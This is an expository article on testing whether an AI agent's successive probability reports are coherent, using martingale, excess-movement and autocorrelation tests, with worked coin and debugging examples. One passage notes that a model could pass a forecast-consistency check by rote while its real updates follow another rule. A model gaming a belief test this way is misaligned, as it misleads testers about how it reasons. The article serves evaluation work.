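# Testing AI agents' running beliefs for coherence without knowing the truth

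## Why a coherent agent cannot predict its own next belief

A coherence test checks whether the probabilities someone reports over time are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct. Economists developed such tests for human forecasters and betting markets, but the tests also apply to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running programs, reading files or searching the web, and acting on what they find. While an agent works, a tester can periodically ask it how probable a claim is, for instance that a program's bug is in a particular component. The sequence of probabilities that one agent reports for one claim over time is called a belief path.

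Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a woman whose probability that the Republicans will win the next presidential election starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two shocking revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. An observer who knows nothing about elections cannot say which of these probabilities was right, but can still check whether they move as a rational learner's would. On a long AI task, this is often the only check a tester can make, because the true answer becomes known late or never.

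The tests rely on the martingale property, which means that the average of a coherent agent's next belief, given everything it knows now, equals its present belief. The agent may be certain that it is about to learn something important, but it cannot expect the news to make it, on average, more or less confident of the claim.

### From Bayes' rule to the martingale property

Bayes' rule fixes how a piece of evidence E changes the probability of a claim H:

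P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a debugging agent believes there is a 40% chance that the fault is in the parser, the part of a program that reads its input. It is about to run a check that fails 90% of the time if the parser is at fault and 30% of the time otherwise. The overall chance that the check fails is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the check fails, the agent should move to 0.36 / 0.54, about 67%. If it passes, the agent should move to 0.04 / 0.46, about 9%.

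The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.09, or about 0.40, which is the agent's current belief. The two match because multiplying P(H given E) by P(E) gives the probability that H and E are both true, and adding these joint probabilities over every possible result of the check gives P(H), by the law of total probability. So if an agent holds one consistent set of probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule, its current belief equals the weighted average of its possible next beliefs.

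Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and the claim that both land heads. The belief starts at 25%. The first toss moves it to 50% if the coin lands heads and to 0% if it lands tails. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 25%. After a first head, the second toss moves the belief to 100% or 0%, and the average is 50%. Because the property holds at each step, it also holds over any number of steps, so before the first toss, the average final belief is also 25%.

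In practice, tests use a slightly stronger statement, that nothing known before an update can forecast the change in a coherent agent's belief. Economists call a quantity known beforehand an instrument. It could be the current belief, the direction of the last change or the number of files the agent has read. The product of the instrument and the coming change in belief must average zero, because the instrument is already fixed and the change averages zero given what is known. Different instruments give different tests. Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, amounts to one choice of instrument.

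The property concerns the average change in belief, so a coherent agent can still predict which way its belief will probably move. Suppose an agent is 95% sure its program works and is about to run a check that will settle the matter. Its belief has a 95% chance of rising by 5 points and a 5% chance of falling by 95 points, so the expected change is zero. A tester who only counted rises and falls across many such cases would find a strong upward trend even though the agent is coherent.

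### What a test without outcomes leaves unchecked

The familiar way to grade probabilities is by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Checking this requires many known outcomes, since a single event cannot show that 70% was wrong.

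Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, showed how the two kinds of check are related. They call a sequence of forecasts of the same event calibrated if each forecast equals the actual probability of the event given that forecast and all the earlier ones. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when it is still a martingale with the outcome (1 or 0) added at the end.

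A test that uses only the reports therefore checks every step except the last, from the final report to the outcome. For example, an agent that always answers 70% to every claim passes every such test because its belief never moves. If only 40% of the claims come true, adding the outcomes to the end of the reports reveals an average final step of minus 30 percentage points. For the same reason, someone who knows the tests can construct a belief path that passes them.

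The theorem is more useful for ruling out calibration. A calibrated sequence must be a martingale, so a sequence that drifts predictably cannot be calibrated, and the tester knows this before any outcome is known.

### The case that beliefs ought to behave this way

The proof assumed that the agent will update by Bayes' rule. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent has to do so, and whether it has to expect that it will. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which says that your probability for a claim today, given that your probability for it tomorrow will be r, should also be r. *Distorted Reflection*, by Briggs, describes this as treating one's future selves as experts. It also gives a rough form of the principle, which is the martingale property that current credence, or degree of belief, should equal expected future credence.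 If a person knew tonight that she would think rain 80% likely tomorrow morning, after seeing the sky, she would have no good reason to say 50% now.

The classic defense of both Reflection and Bayesian updating is a betting argument called the Dutch strategy, or diachronic Dutch book. It describes a bookie who knows nothing about the event that the agent doesn't know and offers only bets the agent considers fair, yet wins money from the agent whatever happens. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls writing up the argument as a course handout in 1972. He thought it was already well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller then presented it, crediting Lewis.

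In the two-coin example, suppose an agent prices everything correctly before the first toss but habitually jumps to 60% instead of 50% when it sees a first head. The bookie makes up to three trades.

1. Before the first toss, the bookie buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both coins land heads. The sale is void if the first coin lands tails.
2. Also before the first toss, the bookie sells the agent, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the first coin lands heads.
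3. If the first coin does land heads, the bookie sells the agent, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both land heads.

After a first tail, only the second trade stands, and the agent has lost 5 cents. After a first head, the two $1 tickets cancel, and the agent has lost 10 cents on their prices and gained 5 cents on the side bet, which is again a net loss of 5 cents. The loss matches the size of the incoherence. Before the first toss, the agent's average next belief is half of 60%, or 30%, which is five points above its current belief of 25%. If the agent erred in the opposite direction, the bookie would reverse the trades.

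How much this betting argument proves is disputed. The bookie has to know the agent's habit in advance, so he cannot plan bets against an agent without a fixed one. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a married couple who disagree about an event can jointly lose money in the same way without either being irrational, which raises the question of why one person's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday should have to agree any more than the couple's do. Briggs starts from another problem, which is that the argument supports Reflection as well as Bayesian updating, and Reflection has apparent counterexamples. If the argument leads to a false conclusion about Reflection, it is hard to trust what it says about updating. Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics without relying on Dutch books. He was still debating the connection in 2023, when his *Reflection and conditionalization* took up Michael Rescorla's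 version of the argument, which uses a weaker notion of a sure loss and makes weaker demands on how well agents know their own minds.

For an AI agent, part of the argument survives these doubts. An operator who spends money or computing time based on each new report is in the same position as the bookie's customer, and will lose some of it to any reversal that somebody could have predicted. That is reason enough to want the property, whether or not rationality strictly requires it.

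### When a sensible agent can expect its belief to drift

The counterexamples matter to a tester because each describes an agent that drifts predictably without updating badly on anything it learns.

The first is forgetting. In William Talbott's 1991 example, a person who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner is certain of it tonight. She also knows that in a year she will have forgotten the dinner and will estimate the probability that she ate spaghetti tonight from how often she eats it. She can therefore predict that her confidence will fall to perhaps 10%, but she would be foolish to lower it now.

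An agent may also expect to become irrational. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it expects to be nearly sure of flying within the hour, but has no reason to be more confident now. Van Fraassen noted that most of his critics' examples resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as concerning learning, or favorable changes of belief in general. On that reading, neither the drug nor the forgotten dinner refutes it. But the tester then has to know which changes in a belief path were favorable, and cannot tell this from the numbers alone.

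The most common exception with language models is reasoning without new evidence. The proof of the martingale property assumes that the agent already sees every logical consequence of what it knows, but real agents do not. An agent asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of some constant is a 7 might sensibly say 10%, then calculate the digit and say 0% or 100%. The agent received no new evidence in between, and Bayes' rule in its textbook form does not allow for the initial 10%.

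"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) addresses this problem with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it at limited risk. One of the paper's theorems establishes a form of the martingale property. As the algorithm keeps running, the gap between its current probability for a statement and its current expectation of its own later probability shrinks toward zero. This holds in the limit and guarantees nothing at any particular moment. Still, it suggests that further thinking is a good justification for a change in belief, but a much weaker one when anyone could have predicted the direction of the change.

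All of these can affect an AI agent on a long task, but forgetting does so most directly. A language model's context is the text in front of it at each step, and a long run produces more text than fits. The software around the model then drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Under Wilkinson and Ferro's theorem, a forecaster may ignore information, but each forecast must use at least everything that the earlier forecasts used. They consider this reasonable because forecasters usually keep access to their old data, but an agent loses some of that access when its context is trimmed.

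In the two-coin example, an agent sees a first head and moves to 50%. Its software then deletes the record of that toss, and the agent goes back to 25%. Another agent sees a first tail, moves to 0%, and also goes back to 25% after losing the record. Over many runs, the average belief is 25% both before and after the deletion, so a test of the average change alone finds nothing wrong. Using the earlier belief as an instrument reveals the problem, because beliefs of 50% always fall and beliefs of 0% always rise. If the summary preserves the agent's last stated probability, the agent can stay at 50% without remembering why, though it may then misjudge later evidence that bears on the lost details.

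Summaries could also cause the kind of drift Christensen describes. If they tend to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them, the agent's confidence will rise with each summary for no good reason. The third exception applies to any agent that reasons between two reports, whether or not its context has been trimmed.

Whether drift caused by trimming the context counts as a fault depends on what is being tested. The model may respond perfectly well to the text it has, while the model and its software together lose information they once had. To judge the model alone, a tester can mark where the software cut the context, test only the stretches between cuts, and choose instruments from what the agent could still see.

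### Whose average?

The martingale property describes an average taken under the agent's own probabilities. The tester has no access to those, so they average over what happened in a collection of runs instead. The two averages agree only if the agent's starting beliefs and its model of its evidence match the world, and this assumption matters more than any of the exceptions above.

Suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the agent believes the coins are fair. It starts at 25% and moves to 50% after a first head, as Bayes' rule requires given what it believes. But the first toss comes up heads in 80% of runs, so the average belief after one toss is 40%. The tester sees a predictable rise of 15 points, even though the agent made no mistake in updating. A wrong starting belief can also cause a predictable change. If the debugging agent starts at 40% but the parser is at fault in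 only 20% of its cases, its average belief after the check is about 33%, even though it understands the check perfectly.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, dropped this assumption and required only that agents apply Bayes' rule to some model of their evidence, right or wrong. Almost nothing then remains testable for a claim with finitely many possible answers. The observed beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating as long as the agents do not, on average, end up giving weight to an answer they had ruled out at the start. If they had ruled nothing out, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with it. Molavi reached this result under conditions that favor the tester: a very large number of identical agents, independent evidence, and beliefs that the tester observes without error.

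The proof gives a way to explain away any drift. Suppose every agent in a large group moves from 50% to 75%, which looks like a clear violation of coherence. The agents would still be coherent if each had given probability two thirds to the evidence it got and one third to other evidence, which no agent received, that would have moved it to 0%. Each agent's expected later belief would then be two thirds of 75%, which is the 50% it started with. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) calls the general condition a "grain", which holds whenever the starting belief is a mixture of the average later belief and something else, as 50% here is a mixture of 75% and 0%.

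Earlier results looked stricter because they assumed more. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) summarizes Shmaya and Yariv's 2016 result that beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule whenever the starting belief lies strictly inside the range that the later beliefs span. Molavi traces that condition to the assumption that agents expect exactly the kinds of evidence that can actually occur. For a yes-or-no claim to which an agent assigns a 50% probability, the requirements compare as follows.

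| What the tester assumes about the agent's model of its evidence | What Bayesian updating then requires |
| --- | --- |
| It does not rule out evidence that does arrive | Nothing |
| It allows for exactly the kinds of evidence that can occur, with any probabilities | Some later beliefs lie above 50% and some below, or none move |
| It gives each kind of evidence its true probability | The average later belief is 50% |

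The martingale tests belong in the last row. A tester who finds drift knows that the agent either updates badly or misjudges its evidence or its starting odds, but can't tell which from the path alone. This ambiguity is a problem for a tester who wants to call the agent irrational, but less of a problem for someone deciding whether to rely on its reports. By Wilkinson and Ferro's theorem, the reports are miscalibrated in either case, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could have improved on them.

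The average also has to include every case. If only the runs in which both coins landed heads are counted, the agent's belief that both would land heads goes from 25% to 50% to 100% every time, so even a perfectly coherent agent appears to drift upward. Choosing claims because they turned out to be true or interesting has the same effect.

A tester can check an agent against its own probabilities by asking, before evidence arrives, what it expects to believe afterwards. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, add this forecast to the usual data, which lets them separate bias in how an agent expects to update from bias in how it interprets the evidence. They call a forecast plausible if the expected future belief equals the present one. The tester can ask an AI agent for a forecast at any step, and an agent that now says 40% but expects to say 55% after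 the next check has contradicted itself, whatever the truth is. The test's weakness is that a model trained on text about martingales can give the right answer by rote, repeating its current number each time it is asked, while its real updates may follow a different rule.

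## The excess-movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) published a test in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that uses the beliefs an agent has already reported, so a tester doesn't have to trust the agent's forecasts of its own beliefs. The test compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. A coherent agent may change its mind often, but on average its belief moves as much as its uncertainty falls. An agent is therefore suspect if its belief keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without settling, and a group of agents is suspect if they all become nearly certain with hardly any movement.

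### Movement and uncertainty

The movement of a belief path is the sum of its squared changes, with probabilities written as numbers between 0 and 1. A belief that goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0 has movement 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125.

The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of a stretch of the path minus the uncertainty at its end. It is negative if the agent ends up less sure, as when its belief goes from 0.25 to 0.5. Uncertainty reduction depends only on the beliefs at the start and end of the stretch, while every step adds to movement.

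Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction. For a single step from p to the next belief p', it is

(p' − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p'(1 − p')]

Multiplying this out gives

p'² − 2pp' + p² − p + p² + p' − p'²

The two p'² terms cancel, and the rest factors into

(2p − 1)(p − p')

The first factor is an instrument because it depends only on the current belief. The second factor is the next change in belief with its sign reversed. Their product therefore averages zero for a coherent agent.

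Over any stretch of a path, a coherent agent's average movement equals its average uncertainty reduction, because the two are equal at each step and the steps add up. This is true whether the evidence is strong or weak, and whether it comes all at once or in pieces. If the answer becomes known, the path ends at 0 or 1 and is called a resolving path. No uncertainty is left at the end, so the average movement over the whole path must equal the uncertainty at the start.

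The two fair coins, with the claim that both land heads, show this in numbers. All four results are equally likely.

| Tosses | Belief path | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, or 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. No single path has this movement. The agent that jumped to 0.6 after a first head, and so lost money to the bookie, has an average movement of 0.2225, an excess of 0.035.

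The test must square the changes in belief because their absolute values can add up to a large total even when the agent is coherent. *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale* (Mertens and Zamir, 1977) shows that, for martingales that stay between 0 and 1, the average sum of absolute changes can grow with the square root of the number of steps. For a belief that starts at one half, 10,000 steps can produce an average total of about 40. A coherent agent's successive changes are uncorrelated, so the average sum of their squares equals the average square of the net change from start to finish, however many steps there are. Augenblick and Rabin point out that Mertens and Zamir had already noted this identity for resolving paths, in a footnote and without comment. As far as Augenblick and Rabin know, nobody had used it to test whether people update rationally.

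The test also works with measures other than squares. A tester could measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, and movement by the matching distance between beliefs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The instrument then becomes the logarithm of the odds, which gives more weight to beliefs near certainty. But if an agent says 0% and later raises that estimate, its movement would be infinite. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares because the formulas are simple and familiar, and they do not claim that squares are statistically best.

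### Reversion toward one half

The formula (2p − 1)(p − p') also shows what kind of incoherence the test detects. If an agent is at 0.75 and its next belief averages 0.70, the excess is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An agent at 0.25 whose next belief averages 0.30 has the same excess. Positive excess movement therefore means that beliefs tend to drift back toward one half, while negative excess means that they tend to drift toward whichever answer the agent already favors.

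Overreaction produces the first pattern, even though an agent that overreacts goes too far in both directions. Suppose an agent gives a 20% probability to a fault in the database and runs a check that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The check points to the database in 32% of cases. A coherent agent moves to 50% if it does and to about 6% if it doesn't, and the weighted average is 20%. If the agent instead treats the one result as two independent results, it moves to 80% or to about 1.5%, and the weighted average is nearly 27%. Overreacting lowers the smaller probability by less than five points, because it was already near zero, but raises the larger one by 30. The agent's average movement is about 40% larger than its uncertainty reduction.

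An agent that gives the result too little weight moves too little for the uncertainty it loses. If it moves only to 33% or 11%, its average next belief is about 18%, which is farther from one half than its starting belief.

The test cannot detect predictable moves that start from 0.5, because the instrument is zero there. If every agent in a group moves from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, movement and uncertainty reduction are both 1/16, so the test detects no fault. The problem is milder for the agent that loses the record of the first coin toss and so returns to 0.25 from either 0.5 or 0. The test detects this fault, because the agent's average movement is 1/8 while its uncertainty ends where it began. But all of the excess comes from the runs that were at 0, and the equally predictable falls from 0.5 contribute nothing.

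### What one path can show

A single path is sometimes enough to reject coherence. For a coherent agent, paths that start at one half have an average movement of 0.25, so very large movement must be rare. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of these paths can have movement above 5, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05 × 5, which is 0.25. A tester who sees movement above 5 can therefore reject coherence at the 5% level, meaning that the test wrongly rejects a coherent agent at most 5% of the time.

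A jump from 5% to 100% would on its own justify rejecting coherence, since a coherent agent makes it at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin showed that many moderate changes can together be just as improbable, even if each one looks reasonable.

Markov's inequality uses only the average movement. A limit on the variance of movement gives a lower cutoff. Augenblick and Rabin derive such a limit by squaring the total movement and splitting the result into two parts.

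1. The first part is the sum of each step's movement squared. No step's movement exceeds 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger, and this part averages at most the initial uncertainty, u.
2. The second part is twice the sum of each step's movement multiplied by all the movement that comes after it. After any step, the movement still to come averages at most 0.25, so this part averages at most u/2.

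The average squared movement is therefore at most 1.5u, and the variance is at most 1.5u − u², which is 0.3125 for u = 0.25. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount, lowers the cutoff from 5 to 2.69.

A different proof gives an even lower cutoff, which is 4 in its simplest form. One step can add at most 1, so any path that ends with movement above 4 must at some point have movement between 2 and 3. It then needs at least 1 more, but the remaining movement averages at most 0.25, so no more than a quarter of the paths that reach this point can go on to exceed 4. If over 5% of all paths exceeded 4, then over 20% would have to reach 2, and average movement would be above 0.4, when it can be at most 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin refine this argument to prove a cutoff of 2.065. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is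 about 1.31.

For a sense of scale, each swing between 0.3 and 0.7 adds 0.16 to movement.

| Basis for the cutoff | Movement | Swings between 0.3 and 0.7 needed to exceed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov's inequality | 5 | 32 |
| Limit on the variance | 2.69 | 17 |
| Refined proof | 2.065 | 13 |
| Numerical work | About 1.31 | 9 |

These cutoffs also apply when nobody learns the answer, because learning it could only add movement. They are lower for paths that start closer to certainty. For a path that starts at 10%, the cutoff is 1.8 using Markov's inequality and 1.64 using the limit on the variance.

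All of them allow for the worst possible pattern of evidence, which makes them very cautious. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a coherent agent that receives a long series of hints, each right 75% of the time. Only 5% of its paths had movement above about 0.65, and only 0.2% reached 1.31. A tester who knew what kind of evidence to expect could therefore reject coherence at a much lower movement. But even a movement of 5 is strong evidence of bad updating only if the agent started with the right odds and understood its evidence correctly.

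### Why too little movement proves nothing

A single path has no corresponding lower cutoff. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If 100 days remain and the chance of a gaffe is about 0.7% each day, he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe raises a coherent observer's belief that he will win by less than one percentage point. If he wins, the belief rises from 50% to 100% with a total movement of only 0.0026, about one hundredth of the initial uncertainty.

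This smooth climb happens in half of all such races, so it is hardly evidence against the observer. Spreading the same risk over more days can make the movement in these races arbitrarily small, but the chance of seeing so little movement is still one half. The other races raise the average, because in them a gaffe drops the belief from 50% or higher to zero. An AI agent that watches a program pass a hundred checks, any of which might have failed, would show the same smooth climb in its belief.

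Showing that beliefs move too little requires several paths. With 200 independent resolving paths that start at one half, total movement averages 50. Augenblick and Rabin prove that it lies between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With 20 paths, the same method gives an upper limit of 16.2 but no lower limit.

### Testing many paths

These limits remain cautious because they still allow for the worst case. For practical use, Augenblick and Rabin recommend an ordinary test of whether an average is zero. The tester calculates (2p − 1)(p − p') for every step of every path and then computes

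Z = √n × X / s

where n is the number of steps, X is their average excess movement and s is the standard deviation of the excess across steps. With enough data, a version of the central limit theorem for martingales makes Z approximately normal for a coherent agent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tester can therefore reject coherence at the 5% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The steps can come from different claims, from paths of different lengths and from paths whose answers never become known.

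For the agent that jumps to 0.6 after a first head, the average excess is 0.0175 per step, with a standard deviation of about 0.118. Ninety runs of two tosses each give 180 steps, for which Z is typically about 2.0. The tester therefore needs roughly 90 runs to have a 50% chance of detecting even a fault this obvious.

Z measures how strong the evidence is, and it grows with the amount of data. To measure the size of the fault, Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. This ratio, called normalized excess movement, is 1 for a coherent agent, and 1.2 means 20% too much movement. It is 1.19 for the agent in the example. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a far higher ratio, 5.18, for people's expectations about their wages.

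The averages must be calculated before dividing. A single step can leave uncertainty unchanged, as when a belief goes from 3/7 to 4/7, and dividing by that step's reduction would mean dividing by zero. The ratio is also useless if uncertainty does not fall on average over the whole sample. The agent that forgets the first toss has an average movement of 1/8 and no average reduction, so its fault appears in X and Z but has no normalized value.

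The beliefs of ten agents that read the same web page will tend to move together, so their steps are not independent, and the standard error has to allow for that. The overall result can also mislead a tester because too much movement early in a task can cancel out too little movement later. A tester can check for this by calculating the statistics separately for each stage, since the identity holds for every stretch of a path.

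Readout noise is random error between the belief an agent holds and the number recorded for it. It raises the test result because it looks like a change of mind followed by a reversal. It adds twice its variance to the average excess of each step, so an error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 0.005. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI agents, treats this inflation as something to correct for.

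### How much movement the test needs

Counting observations, the usual way to judge whether a sample is large enough, fails for this test, as the example of the politician shows. If the politician wins, the observer's belief starts every day after the first above one half and then rises a little, so excess movement is zero on the first day and negative on the other 99. These values give a Z of about −12.7, which would normally be overwhelming evidence against coherence. But the observer is perfectly coherent, and half of all races produce this result. Adding more days makes the false result even stronger.

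The sample has many observations but lacks the rare, large falls that balance the small rises. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the test only if the total movement across all paths is at least 3. The winning race has a total of only 0.0026. Reaching 3 without a single gaffe would take more than a thousand such races, which is practically impossible, so a sample of these races that satisfies the rule will almost certainly contain some of the large falls.

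The number 3 comes from simulations. Augenblick and Rabin generated more than 300,000 mixtures of belief changes that a coherent agent could produce, and drew 1,000 samples from each. They counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected coherence. When they required a total movement of only 0.5, the error rate stayed below 10% for 73% of the mixtures. When they required 3, it stayed below 10% for 97% of them, though raising the requirement from 2.5 to 3 made no difference. A few extreme mixtures still produced too many false rejections when total movement was above 5, so the rule doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

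It also gives a rough minimum for planning an experiment. A coherent agent's average movement on a resolving path equals its initial uncertainty, so reaching a total movement of 3 takes about 12 paths that start at 50%, or more than 60 that start at 5%.

### Checking beliefs at only some times

A tester does not have to ask for a belief after every piece of evidence. If the tester asks only before the first toss and after the second, the belief goes from 0.25 to 1 a quarter of the time and from 0.25 to 0 the rest of the time. The average movement is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625, again 3/16. The reports are the same as those of a coherent agent that saw both tosses at once. On a long AI task, the tester can therefore ask every fifty steps, or at irregular intervals, without making a coherent agent look incoherent.

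Asking less often also reduces the readout noise that builds up over the run, but the tester can miss faults between the reports. If the tester asks the forgetful agent for its belief only before the first toss and after the record disappears, the agent answers 25% both times and appears to have done nothing wrong.

The test needs more care when the agent decides when to report. Suppose it gives a new probability after a first head but stays silent after a first tail. The tester then sees only moves from 0.25 to 0.5, which look like a strong drift toward one half. Augenblick and Rabin note that adding the final answer to the end of every path solves this problem, because the silent runs then appear as moves from 0.25 to 0. If the answer never becomes known, the tester should set the report times in advance rather than rely on probabilities the agent happens to mention while it works.

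### Expected values and the problem of scale

If a question has several possible answers, such as which of five components contains a bug, the tester can ask for the probability of each and add up movement and uncertainty over all five. The averages still match. But agents often report numbers other than probabilities. If an agent reports only an expected value, such as the number of hours it expects a repair to take, no amount of movement is enough to show incoherence.

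Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a forecast that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the forecast is a probability, a coherent agent would almost never do this. But suppose it is the expected value of a quantity that could be plus or minus 10 billion. An agent at 0.99 can be almost certain that its next forecast will be 0.01, as long as there is also about one chance in 10 billion that it will jump to 10 billion. The likely small fall and the very unlikely huge rise average out to zero. If there is a similar chance of a huge fall each time the forecast is at 0.01, a coherent agent is almost certain to bounce back and forth a hundred times. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is a set of possible outcomes that makes the sequence as likely as one wishes.

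To judge whether such movement is excessive, the tester needs to know the variance, which measures how widely the agent thinks the outcome could range around its forecast. The average movement of an expected value equals the average fall in that variance. If the outcome eventually becomes known, the tester needs to ask for the variance only once, at the start. Limits on the outcome also cap the average movement. If a program's score has to be between 0 and 100 and the agent expects 40, average movement cannot exceed 60 × 40, or 2,400. The tester doesn't need to ask for the variance of a yes-or-no claim, because it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the agent states.

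Tests for excess movement grew out of research on share prices, which has the same problem. The best-known early example is Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981). In a simple theory of markets, a share's price is the best available forecast of the present value of its future dividends. The error of a best forecast must be uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise one could use the forecast to reduce the error. The variance of the outcome is therefore the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the error, so such a forecast cannot vary more than the outcome.

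Shiller compared US share prices with the present value of the dividends that companies later paid, after removing long-run growth from both. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, the standard deviation was about 50 for prices and 9 for the present value of dividends. For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, it was about 356 for prices and 27 for the present value of dividends. Across all his comparisons, Shiller concluded that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile. He compared this to a weather forecaster whose forecasts swung that much more than the temperature did.

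Shiller had to estimate how uncertain investors should have been from how much dividends had varied in the past. He acknowledged that this estimate could be wrong, because investors may have had good reason to fear disasters that never came. Changes in the rate at which investors discount future dividends could also move prices, though he calculated that real interest rates would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5% to explain the Standard and Poor's figures. Other economists objected that tests of this kind reject rational pricing too easily in small samples. *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (1986) used a limit on the variance of unexpected price changes that holds even if prices and dividends have no stable long-run level, and found that the actual variance was up to twenty times that limit.

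Augenblick and Rabin's test needs no model of dividends or interest rates, because it checks beliefs only against each other. But if an agent sensibly allowed for rare failures and the sample happens to contain none, the sample will still show too little movement.

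## Tests for predictable drift, and how often each test catches a fault

The excess-movement test belongs to a family of tests that multiply the next change in belief by an instrument and check whether the products average zero. Foster and Stine (2021) point out in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that any function of the earlier beliefs can serve as the instrument. No sample is large enough to try every such function, so the tester has to guess which faults are likely and choose instruments that would reveal them.

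| Instrument | Fault that the test looks for |
| --- | --- |
| A constant, such as 1 | Beliefs rise on average, or fall on average |
| The previous change in belief | Changes tend to reverse, or to continue |
| The belief's distance from one half | Beliefs drift toward one half, or away from it |
| The belief's distance from a suspected target | Beliefs drift toward the target, or away from it |

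Using a constant gives the average-drift test, which checks whether the average change in belief is zero. It suits an agent that becomes more confident at every step that its program works, whatever it finds. The tester has to word the claims consistently. If half of them read "the program works" and the other half "the program has a bug", the same optimism raises some beliefs and lowers others, and the average change can be zero.

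Average drift can also cancel out within a path. This happens with the agent that jumps to 60% instead of 50% when the first of two coins lands heads. Its belief rises by 5 points on average at the first toss and falls by 5 points on average at the second, so its average change over the whole path is zero. The previous change works better as an instrument. After a first head, the belief has risen by 35 points and will fall by 10 on average. After a first tail, it stays at zero. The product of the two changes averages −0.0175 but should average zero.

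Augenblick and Rabin suggest using a belief's distance from a target to test for motivated belief, such as when a forecaster keeps returning to the answer they want. The tester must name the target in advance. Since the distance from a target is the distance from one half plus a constant, this test combines the excess-movement and average-drift tests. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the current belief in a regression, which in effect measures that belief's distance from the sample average.

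### Using earlier changes to predict the next one

After a belief falls from 90% to 70%, the next change should be upward if the agent's changes tend to reverse, but downward if its beliefs tend to drift toward one half. Autocorrelation tests check for reversals, using earlier changes as instruments. They suit an agent that overreacts to a surprising result and corrects itself at the next report. But the tester has to know how long the correction takes, because a test of neighboring changes may miss a correction that comes three reports later. The excess-movement test avoids this problem because it checks for drift toward one half, which is a fixed point.

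To allow for slower corrections, a tester can include several earlier changes at once. The Ljung–Box and Box–Pierce tests do this by adding up squared correlations over several lags. A rejection means that some earlier changes help predict the next one, but does not show which ones or in what direction.

The variance-ratio test, which Lo and MacKinlay applied to stock prices in 1988, gives a result that is easier to interpret. Its two-step version divides the variance of two-step changes by twice the variance of one-step changes. If changes are uncorrelated, this ratio should be 1. A belief that alternates between 30% and 70% has a ratio of zero, because every second report is the same. The ratio minus 1 is roughly the correlation between neighboring changes.

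The variance-ratio test is closely related to the excess-movement test. On a resolving path, the movement between all the reports and the movement between every second report should each equal the initial uncertainty on average. The variance-ratio test compares these two movements with each other, while the excess-movement test compares movement with the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin expect the excess-movement test to be more powerful because the tester can calculate the initial uncertainty from the first report and doesn't have to estimate it.

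Readout noise also affects these tests because it makes a belief seem to change and then reverse. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* notes that neighboring changes share a report, whose noise enters them with opposite signs, so their average product falls by the variance of the noise. A tester can avoid this by skipping the immediately preceding change and using the one before it as the instrument. Those two changes share no report, so the noise doesn't shift their average product as long as errors in different reports are unrelated.

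### Why standard autocorrelation tests fail on beliefs

Belief changes vary widely in size. An agent at 50% may move 25 points after one check, while an agent at 99% usually moves less than one point. The standard autocorrelation tests assume that all changes have the same variance, so they count thousands of tiny changes near certainty as if each were as informative as a large one. They therefore badly underestimate how much a correlation can vary by chance.

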